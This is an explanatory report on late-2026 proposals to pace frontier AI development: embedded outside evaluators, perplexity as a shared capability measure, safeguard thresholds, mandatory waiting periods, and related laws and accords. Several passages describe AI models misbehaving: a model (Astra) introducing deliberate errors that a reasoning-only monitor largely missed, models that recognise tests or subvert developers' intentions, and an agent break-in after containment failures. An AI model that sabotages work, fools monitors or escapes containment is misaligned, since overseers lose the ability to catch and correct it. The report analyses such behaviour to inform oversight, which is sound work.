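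The November delay did not appear to hurt Anthropic's share price. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, though besides the possible causes already mentioned, they were recovering from a fall the week before, according to The Business Times. Investors had also known since October, before the shares were listed, about a pretraining delay of more than a month, so the price should already have reflected its cost. The new information on 30 November was mainly the hold on releases, the 14-day rule, the staff moves and the proposals for Congress. Some investors may have read the essay as a sign that Anthropic's unreleased models were very strong.

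A delay may also save money. A break-in by an agent can lead to lawsuits, investigations and weeks of emergency work. OpenAI had to pause twice within two months because its containment had failed. The companies' accounts cover only what they gave up by delaying, and nobody has estimated how much the preventive delays saved.

### Did rivals follow, or gain?

Anthropic gained most visibly from OpenAI's troubles. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, minutes before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and three days before news of OpenAI's pause. On 28 October, Mowshowitz still considered Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available, and expected it to stay ahead at least until GPT-6.2 arrived. OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 probably gave Anthropic a few more weeks in the lead shortly before it sold shares to the public, though Opus 5.5 might have beaten GPT-6.1 anyway.

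Google also kept releasing models. According to Freedom Bunker, it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, ending with Gemini 4 Neon. Google says Neon ranks first on an index of coding agents. Neon came out a day after GPT-6.2 Astra and 12 days before Amodei's essay. Google therefore did not hold back its launches while OpenAI and Anthropic were talking about pacing, but Neon's release is not evidence that Google gained from Anthropic's delay. Google must have trained Neon well before releasing it, and Anthropic's postponed training run would not have produced a finished model by the release date. The delay could start to affect the competition only when Anthropic's next model arrives late.

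Companies in China had no reason to wait either. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Freedom Bunker puts it 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index of model quality. A single index can make two models look closer than they are in use, but a small gap still makes a delay riskier for American companies that worry about Chinese competition.

No company is known to have announced a delay to match a rival's. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in August, but each was dealing with its own incidents. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Altman agreed, adding that pacing did not mean stopping and that companies need not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. He also supported access for independent evaluators, according to ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. The same report cites a Washington Post finding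 that OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading companies kept releasing advanced models despite such calls.

So far, rivals have more readily copied measures that take little development time than measures that delay development. This only partly fits Amodei's "Race to the Top." If a recruit or customer asks why a company has no outside evaluators, the company can invite some without postponing a model, but giving up six weeks in a close race is much more to ask.

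In August, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, had already questioned the value of acting alone. If people want to stay in charge of their civilisation, he argued in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), "it will take more than a unilateral temporary pause". On 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its steps, OpenAI published an essay that proposed limits for every company and promised to publish more about its own progress, but did not announce a matching delay.

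## What shared tools are proposed, and how would each work?

A company that delays alone can't make its rivals delay, and often can't tell how careful they are. In 2026, people inside and outside the companies proposed tools to deal with this, including evaluators who work inside each company, a common measure of capability, thresholds that no company may pass without better safeguards, and a waiting period that applies to everyone.

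### The letter that asked for tools

On 28 July 2026, about two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning development in which AI does the research. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as a way to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary".

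The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, later gave the number as 1,324. The signers include Amodei, Clark and Kaplan of Anthropic, Pachocki of OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI and now at Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter by the day after launch, Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so the letter was not a staff protest against the companies.

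The letter doesn't specify which tools to build or who would decide when to use them. This probably made it easier for employees of rival companies to sign. The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws were more specific about who should act. In a 4 September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the companies to immediately set up a mutually agreed pacing framework, and to work together until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken capabilities.

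### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei proposes, as a first step in pacing AI development, that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company keeps to its safety practices, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei considers this access the key to verifying any promise to slow down. For example, if a company promised not to use a new model in its research for two weeks, these evaluators could check its internal usage records to see whether it kept that promise, which an ordinary evaluator, who receives only the model, couldn't do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that such evaluators can check a company's claims "at the level of nuts and bolts".

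Anthropic announced its first arrangement of this kind on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

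These terms are better than those for METR's study of Anthropic's pace, which let the company redact anything non-public. METR's next report should show how much difference they make. The ban on information about architecture could still matter a good deal, because some design changes may make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, and METR would have to rely partly on Anthropic's word about them.

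Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for its "embedded evaluators", and METR is so far the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the bottom tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is currently in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information than those in the bottom tier and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge.

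OpenAI followed on 16 November by signing agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will carry out two assessments focused on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, one on alignment and one on monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

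Mowshowitz sets out Apollo's terms with OpenAI in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not ask it to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo has less freedom to publish what employees say in conversation. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing without knowing what it was.

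If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must also involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That will discourage employees who want to report problems privately. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

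Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but OpenAI's November terms fall short, as both Von Arx and Mowshowitz argue. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more employees. Apollo's new arrangement is still a big improvement on the three days it had with Astra, because Apollo can now study training data, unreleased models and records of flagged behaviour for months.

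### Can the companies choose their own inspectors?

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside large banks. Large banks get teams of resident examiners with decades of established procedure to draw on. The AI programmes are small by comparison, and Anthropic has nearly 900 employees for each METR evaluator. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they will spend most of their time trying to keep up with internal documents.

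A more serious difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, whereas a bank doesn't choose its supervisors, who work for an authority that can order the bank to change. No law requires the two companies to renew an agreement with an evaluator that embarrasses them, so an evaluator that wants to return next year has some reason to soften its criticism.

Money could create a second conflict. Anthropic expects evaluators to be independent of the developer, for example by holding no shares in it and receiving no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR already refuses payment from the companies it evaluates. But someone has to pay for a team that works inside a company for months, and few organisations have both the skills and an independent source of money. METR is now working inside both Anthropic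 and OpenAI, which could help it compare the two but also makes much of the public's knowledge about both companies depend on one non-profit. If all the companies paid into a common fund and an independent body assigned the evaluators, no company would choose or pay its own, but nobody has set up such a body.

### A common measure of capability

Evaluators can check whether a company follows a rule, but a rule about capability also needs a measure that means the same thing at every company. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that companies compare their models by how well they predict text after pretraining. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues for this measure and reports OpenAI's scores since GPT-3.5.

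A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. To score the model, a tester takes text that was not in its training data and records the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of *N* tokens, the log-perplexity is the negative mean of the logarithms of these probabilities:

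log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ), where *n* = *N*

Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to −4.61, so the log-perplexity is 4.61/4, or 1.15. The perplexity is *e* raised to that power, or 3.16. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among three equally likely tokens. If the model had given every token a probability of 1, the log-perplexity would be 0 and the perplexity would be 1.

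The table gives OpenAI's figures with the matching perplexities. OpenAI doesn't state which logarithm it used, so the conversion assumes the natural logarithm, the usual choice in training language models. With base-2 logarithms, GPT-3.5's perplexity would be 1.99 instead of 2.69.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
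| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive written reasoning |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| The next range | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities, still unknown |

The drop from 0.76 to the next range is about as large as the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which most users noticed, even though the differences look tiny. The scores can also be converted to the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gives the correct token, which rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% at 0.76 and would be about 50% in the next range.

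Perplexity remains useful as models improve, unlike many question sets. A company can also track it during pretraining, so it could stop at an agreed limit before anyone had a finished model to use or steal. Tests of hacking or biology usually detect an ability only after the model has it.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity a natural measure on which to base limits. Another METR employee prefers it to computing power as a measure, because companies now gain much of their speed by using computing more efficiently. A limit on computing power would not cover those gains, but perplexity would reflect the ones made in pretraining.

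### Why one company's 0.76 is not another's

Scores depend on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total error of 760. A model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.76, while one that splits it into 800 longer tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.95 and looks worse than GPT-4. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead would solve this. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI split text differently for GPT-4o than for GPT-4, and it isn't clear that the published graph corrects for this.

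The choice of text is harder to fix. OpenAI measured its scores on its own internal code because it relies on those scores most. Outsiders can't repeat the test without seeing that code. A rival's model might do badly only because it has seen less code in OpenAI's style, and the rival could pick a text on which its own model did better. Microsoft's head of AI has also objected that companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

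An outside body could write or collect fresh text, keep it secret, and test every company's model on it. It would need access to models straight after pretraining, and companies guard those models closely. It would also have to replace the text before it leaked into anyone's training data, and decide how much of it to make code, science or ordinary prose. Any mix would favour some companies over others. This still seems achievable within months if the companies agreed, because it requires little new science. Comparing each company's new models only with its own earlier ones would be easier, and Mowshowitz thinks that would be useful enough to start with.

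The other large problem is that perplexity misses whatever a model gains after pretraining, and a common text would not solve this. OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later training and from reasoning models. If companies had agreed in 2023 to stop a little below GPT-4's score, the agreement would probably have allowed GPT-5.2, although it was far more capable than GPT-4.

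A limit based on perplexity alone would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which would not count towards the limit. Pachocki acknowledges this gap and wants limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". But those measurements bring back the problems of ordinary tests, including models that cheat or recognise that they are being tested.

Nobody knows which abilities a model will have at a given score, either. Pachocki concedes that OpenAI could not have predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development whom Mowshowitz quotes, makes the same point more bluntly. A limit at 0.70 could therefore be stricter than necessary, or it could take effect only after the dangerous ability had appeared.

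Text is never fully predictable, so even an ideal model would score above zero. If the lowest possible score is 0.60, a model at 0.76 has 0.16 of avoidable error, and reaching 0.70 removes 38% of it. If the lowest possible score is 0.30, the same improvement removes only 13% of the avoidable error. Pachocki doesn't know the lowest possible score, but expects small drops in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach it. Limits spaced at equal steps could therefore allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

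OpenAI's graph, which shows a steep improvement in 2026, is also in doubt. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the improvement could be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test data. Other companies' figures would help settle the matter, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that they have not been published. Mowshowitz has called on Anthropic to release its scores, or to explain why it thinks perplexity is a poor measure and name a better one.

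### Thresholds that require better safeguards

For a measure to limit anything, someone has to decide what happens at a particular score. On 30 November, eight days after Pachocki's proposal, Altman and Brockman set out two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is that AI's intelligence relative to people should be limited, though the limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is that a company should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it passes each of a series of capability thresholds.

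The limit on how far an AI may get ahead of people would apply even to an AI that did exactly what its developers intended. Altman and Brockman argue that people might lose control of something vastly beyond their understanding even if it behaved well. Better monitoring would not remove this risk, which is separate from misalignment. But perplexity can't currently measure how far an AI is ahead of people. OpenAI calls it the closest approximation of a "model IQ", but a human IQ score compares a person with other people, and OpenAI's perplexity scale includes no human score.

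For the second principle, the essay proposes thresholds based on perplexity and other tests, with the conditions for passing the first threshold focused on monitorability. For example, companies might set the first threshold at a log-perplexity of 0.70 and require a monitor that catches 95% of a model's attempts at sabotage. A company would then train its model until it reached 0.70, stop, and continue only after its monitor met that requirement.

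A company could pass or fail depending on which test it chose. In one of OpenAI's tests of Astra, a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning missed most of its deliberate errors. In another, a monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught every attack.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the essay gives no number for the first threshold, names nobody to verify that companies respect it, and sets no penalty for breaking it. The essay says that applying the standards will require some judgement, but not whose. Altman described the proposal as a "high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The details do matter, because a company could support the proposal in its present form without changing anything it does.

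Three years earlier, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more specific, suggesting that companies might agree to limit the growth of frontier capabilities to a certain rate per year, with the backing of a new organisation. It also predicted that the most powerful projects would eventually need an international authority, like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, to audit them and restrict their use. The new essay offers a better idea of what to measure, but gives governments no particular role.

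Amodei wants the government to be able to block the training or use of a model whose capabilities pass certain limits unless its safeguards have improved to match, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The government would have to follow a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Amodei has welcomed OpenAI's measure as a step towards a common scale, so the main disagreement is over who should enforce the limits.

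Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, would go further than either company. He supports giving the government this power, but doubts that anyone can apply thresholds without making contested judgements about whether safeguards are good enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, since an inspector can count chips without first deciding whether a model is safe. The cap would have to fall over time, because researchers who find more efficient methods can still make fast progress under it.

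### A waiting period for everyone

A waiting period avoids both problems, because an inspector can check the dates without judging whether a model is safe. Amodei proposes that a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" should not help improve future frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could then extend the wait substantially. Anthropic's own 14-day rule is a voluntary version of this.

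The wait would apply only to using the model to develop new ones. Researchers could keep using older models for that, and a company could still sell the model and use it for ordinary business. Work on alignment and security would presumably be exempt too, as it is under Anthropic's rule, although some of that work also makes models more capable.

How much this would slow development depends on how much each model speeds up the work on the next. Suppose a company needs 180 days to build a new model with its existing tools, and each new model doubles the speed of research. The first new model is ready on day 180 in every case. The table shows when the later models would be ready if the company always used the best model it was allowed to.

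| New model | No wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Day 270 | Day 300 | Day 315 |
| Third | Day 315 | Day 375 | Day 405 |
| Fourth | Day 338 | Day 420 | Day 450 |

A 60-day wait delays the second model by only 30 days, because the company keeps working at half speed. But the delays accumulate, and the fourth model is 82 days late. Models still arrive faster and faster under either wait. Without a wait, the example would produce infinitely many models by day 360. It exaggerates the acceleration, since real researchers also have to wait for computing power and training runs.

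Lifland's group used a much more detailed model, in which a wait of 60 to 90 days applied to every small improvement starting in January 2027. The group's median estimate was that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The group estimated that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thinks this figure is slightly too low.

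These estimates are highly uncertain, but they suggest that a repeated wait slows self-improvement more than a single delay does, and that 90 days is not enough to give Amodei the extra year or two he would like for alignment research. Lifland recommends a longer wait and thinks many years of slowdown would be needed to make the risk very small.

### How a company could get round the wait

The easiest way to avoid the rule would be to improve a model in small steps. If only "significantly greater" capabilities trigger a waiting period, a company could make ten upgrades of 4% each and improve a model by 48% without ever waiting. A rule could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period, but the agency would still need a way to measure the difference. Perplexity alone wouldn't be enough, because it would miss improvements made by reinforcement learning.

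Deciding when the wait begins could also cause disputes. Training has no obvious end, because companies keep adjusting models after release. If the wait began at the end of pretraining, much of it could pass while the company was still training the model, leaving testers little time with the finished version. If it began only after the last adjustment, even a small fix might restart it.

A company could also pass on a new model's abilities indirectly. The new model might write training data for an older one, or write a general programming tool that researchers then use every day. Amodei's proposed wording seems to forbid writing the training data, since it would improve a future model, but the programming tool is harder to classify. If the new model is already on sale, rivals could use it to improve their own models too, and the seller might not be able to tell this use from ordinary programming.

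Embedded evaluators could check much of this. They could compare records of every internal request to the new model with the list of projects allowed to use it, look for large amounts of unexplained computing, and ask researchers which model they were using. Access to Slack would help, because researchers who had found a loophole would probably discuss it there. Records inside one company would not show how outside customers used the model, so the agency would also need evaluators at the rivals.

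### What is still missing

Of these four tools, only embedded evaluators are already in use, and each tool depends on something a single company can't provide.

| Tool | What it needs from rivals | What it needs from governments | What it needs from science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Similar access and freedom to publish at every company | Power to require access and to appoint evaluators whom the companies have not chosen | Better ways to find out whether training rewards hidden misbehaviour |
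| Common capability measure | Scores on the same secret text | Little at first; later, power to demand scores from companies that refuse | A measure that includes gains after pretraining, and a way to predict which abilities come with a score |
| Thresholds tied to safeguards | Agreement on the first limit and the conditions for passing it | An authority to verify and penalise, unless companies can enforce the limits themselves | A successor to monitoring written reasoning, and tests that models can't recognise |
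| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | The same wait, with the same starting point and exemptions | A law, and an agency that can inspect records and lengthen the wait | A way to measure "significantly greater" capabilities and to separate safety work from capabilities work |

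## How soon could agreements or laws put shared tools in place?

In early December 2026, no American law required a waiting period or shared capability thresholds. The laws that have passed mostly make companies disclose how they test their models, although the European Union's law also requires them to test.

### The laws that have passed

The EU's AI Act is the strongest of these laws. A company that sells one of the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can test a model itself, fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and order it to restrict or withdraw the model. But the Act sets no minimum testing period, and companies don't need the Commission's approval before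 a launch, so an order would usually come after customers had the model. The Commission also has little power over a model that a company uses only in-house in California.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework, but the company decides what to promise in it, and SB 53 sets no minimum testing time. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A promise that appears only in the scaling policy may therefore be harder for California to enforce.

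New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar disclosure rules and gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. An auditor could discover that a company had skipped a test it promised, but the company might release several models between audits. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass all three state laws.

| Law | Start | Does it require testing? | Does it set a minimum time? | Can it stop a release? |
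|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | Yes | No | Yes, though usually after launch |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Only what the company's framework promises | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much as in California | No | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | It requires an annual audit | None known | No known power |

The closest thing the United States has to a fixed testing period is a voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before their public release, which Trump ordered officials to set up in June 2026. The order gives the government 30 days with a model if the company chooses to take part, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, but Trump put off signing it after the industry objected. Thirty days is still ten times as long as Apollo had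 with GPT-6 Astra.

### What six companies promised at the White House

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, and to have both an internal team and an independent auditor check that the monitoring works. A committee of independent board members would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems. The accord adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

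Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company could therefore pass an audit it designed itself.

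The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. Four weeks is a short time to find an auditor, though Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators who might qualify. The deadlines are harder to meet for companies that have announced no such arrangement.

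No other American arrangement covers all the leading companies so soon. However, the accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so a company could meet every deadline and begin a much larger training run the next day.

Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who are to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the 120 days run from the announcement on 4 October, the report is due around 1 February. The group is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI, but its stated purpose is to keep America in the lead, so it seems unlikely to recommend a slowdown.

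### What Amodei wants Congress to pass

Three of Amodei's five principles would legally require embedded evaluators, the 60 to 90 day wait and capability thresholds. Under the other two, companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it, using it in-house or releasing it, and government agencies, or private testers they license, would test each model.

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile but detailed opinion piece, reports that Amodei would have the federal testing centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, set the thresholds. The centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Anthropic took in about $10 million every hour and a half in the third quarter. The centre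 would need far more money and staff before it could judge whether several companies' safeguards were good enough.

The same article also makes a more technical objection, claiming that draft legislation circulated by Anthropic's lobbyists covers any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, while today's frontier models use about 10^27. If so, the law would also apply to models trained with about a hundredth of the computing that frontier models use, although Amodei says he wants to regulate frontier companies. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26. Lawmakers could fix this by changing one number, so the objection is a weak argument against the rest of the plan.

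Amodei's plan has critics on both sides. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the plan got an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), AI safety experts object that the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently.

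A harder dispute is over pre-emption, where a federal law overrides state laws. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. In its June framework, Anthropic accepts pre-emption only if the federal law is at least as strong as the one it proposes. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) quotes a Utah lawmaker who objected to a three-year pre-emption clause in the proposed Frontier AI Act, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". The head of an industry association replied that companies need one national standard.

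The order in which these provisions take effect also matters. If Congress overrode state laws at once and left an agency to work out the tests later, companies would face fewer rules in the meantime than they do now. OpenAI published its own legislative framework in June, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that it specified the pre-emption of state laws in far more detail than the measures, thresholds and assessors on which the rest of the framework depended.

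### The votes in Congress

Republicans have controlled Congress for the past two years and passed little on AI safety. In January, Democrats will take over with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote.

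Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, one of the more developed bills. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict, expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when AI helps build new models. The reported changes do not include a waiting period or a power to block a model. Her Republican co-author had not accepted the changes by the end of November. Other proposals include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and a compulsory "kill switch". Lawmakers have not agreed on the main ideas or on which committees would handle the subject, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

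Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so even a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. The president could then veto the bill. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

Trump has given little indication that he would sign a law regulating AI. In September, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". But he also signed an accord that mentions possible legislation, so he might accept a law requiring the audits that companies have already promised. A mandatory wait would conflict with his view that America must move fast to beat China.

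Lawmakers could attach AI rules to this year's defence act. They are negotiating to add three bills on chip exports to the act, which must pass before the end of December, according to The Business Times. Amodei and OpenAI support these bills, which would restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The bills wouldn't slow any American company, but they could protect some of the lead that Amodei is willing to give up for a slowdown.

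The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours starting with domestic rules instead of waiting for an international agreement. The group thinks the government could already require companies to pace development, without Congress and with little preparation. A reader replied on the group's blog that no law lets anyone do this. The objection matters because a company could challenge an order in court and keep training if a judge suspended the order. The current president is also unlikely to issue one.

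### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

OpenAI's proposal relies on standards that companies would agree among themselves, seemingly without Congress, but American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to hold back new models for 60 days, customers could claim that the three had conspired to keep better products off the market. Even if the government informally promised not to prosecute, much of the risk would remain, because private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses.

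Good intentions might not be a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies could distinguish their case by pointing to a specific technical standard, but their argument would be similar.

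Altman sees no need to wait for an exemption. Amodei thinks governments may need to provide limited ones, according to NDTV Profit. Both can be right, because the legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Inviting evaluators, sharing information about attacks and adopting a common test are fairly safe. A company can also delay its own model, and rivals can lobby together for a law. The risk arises when companies promise each other to train or release less, which an agreed capability limit would require.

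A useful exemption would therefore have to cover limits on training and release, protect companies from private and state lawsuits, and exclude any discussion of prices, customers or wages. Government officials could attend the meetings and end the arrangement if companies abused it. Congress has already allowed something similar through the Defense Production Act, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency used in 2020 to let competing companies coordinate medical supplies with some protection from antitrust claims. That law is meant to increase production, so using it to slow AI would be hard to justify. An American exemption also would not bind European courts, which apply their own rules on exceptions to competition law.

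The current enforcers may not be sympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and is vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, has warned companies against using safety concerns to win rules that give them an anti-competitive "moat". A limit written by today's leading companies could keep newcomers behind them. If Congress imposed the limit itself, the companies would need neither an agreement nor an exemption. A broad exemption could take as long to obtain as that law.

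### Britain's plan and China's answer

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims, none of which limits the pace of development: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks, independent experts check their work, and AI serves the public. UK AISI is to publish proposed standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

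The G20 is a sensible place to start because it includes the home countries of every leading AI company. But its members act by consensus, and the agreements their leaders sign don't bind companies until each country passes its own rules. The leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Britain's Andy Burnham has acknowledged the world can't wait that long.

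China reacted badly to Amodei's September essay. A foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to Hot Air. The reaction is not surprising, since Amodei had asked Beijing to cooperate while urging Washington to cut off more of China's chips.

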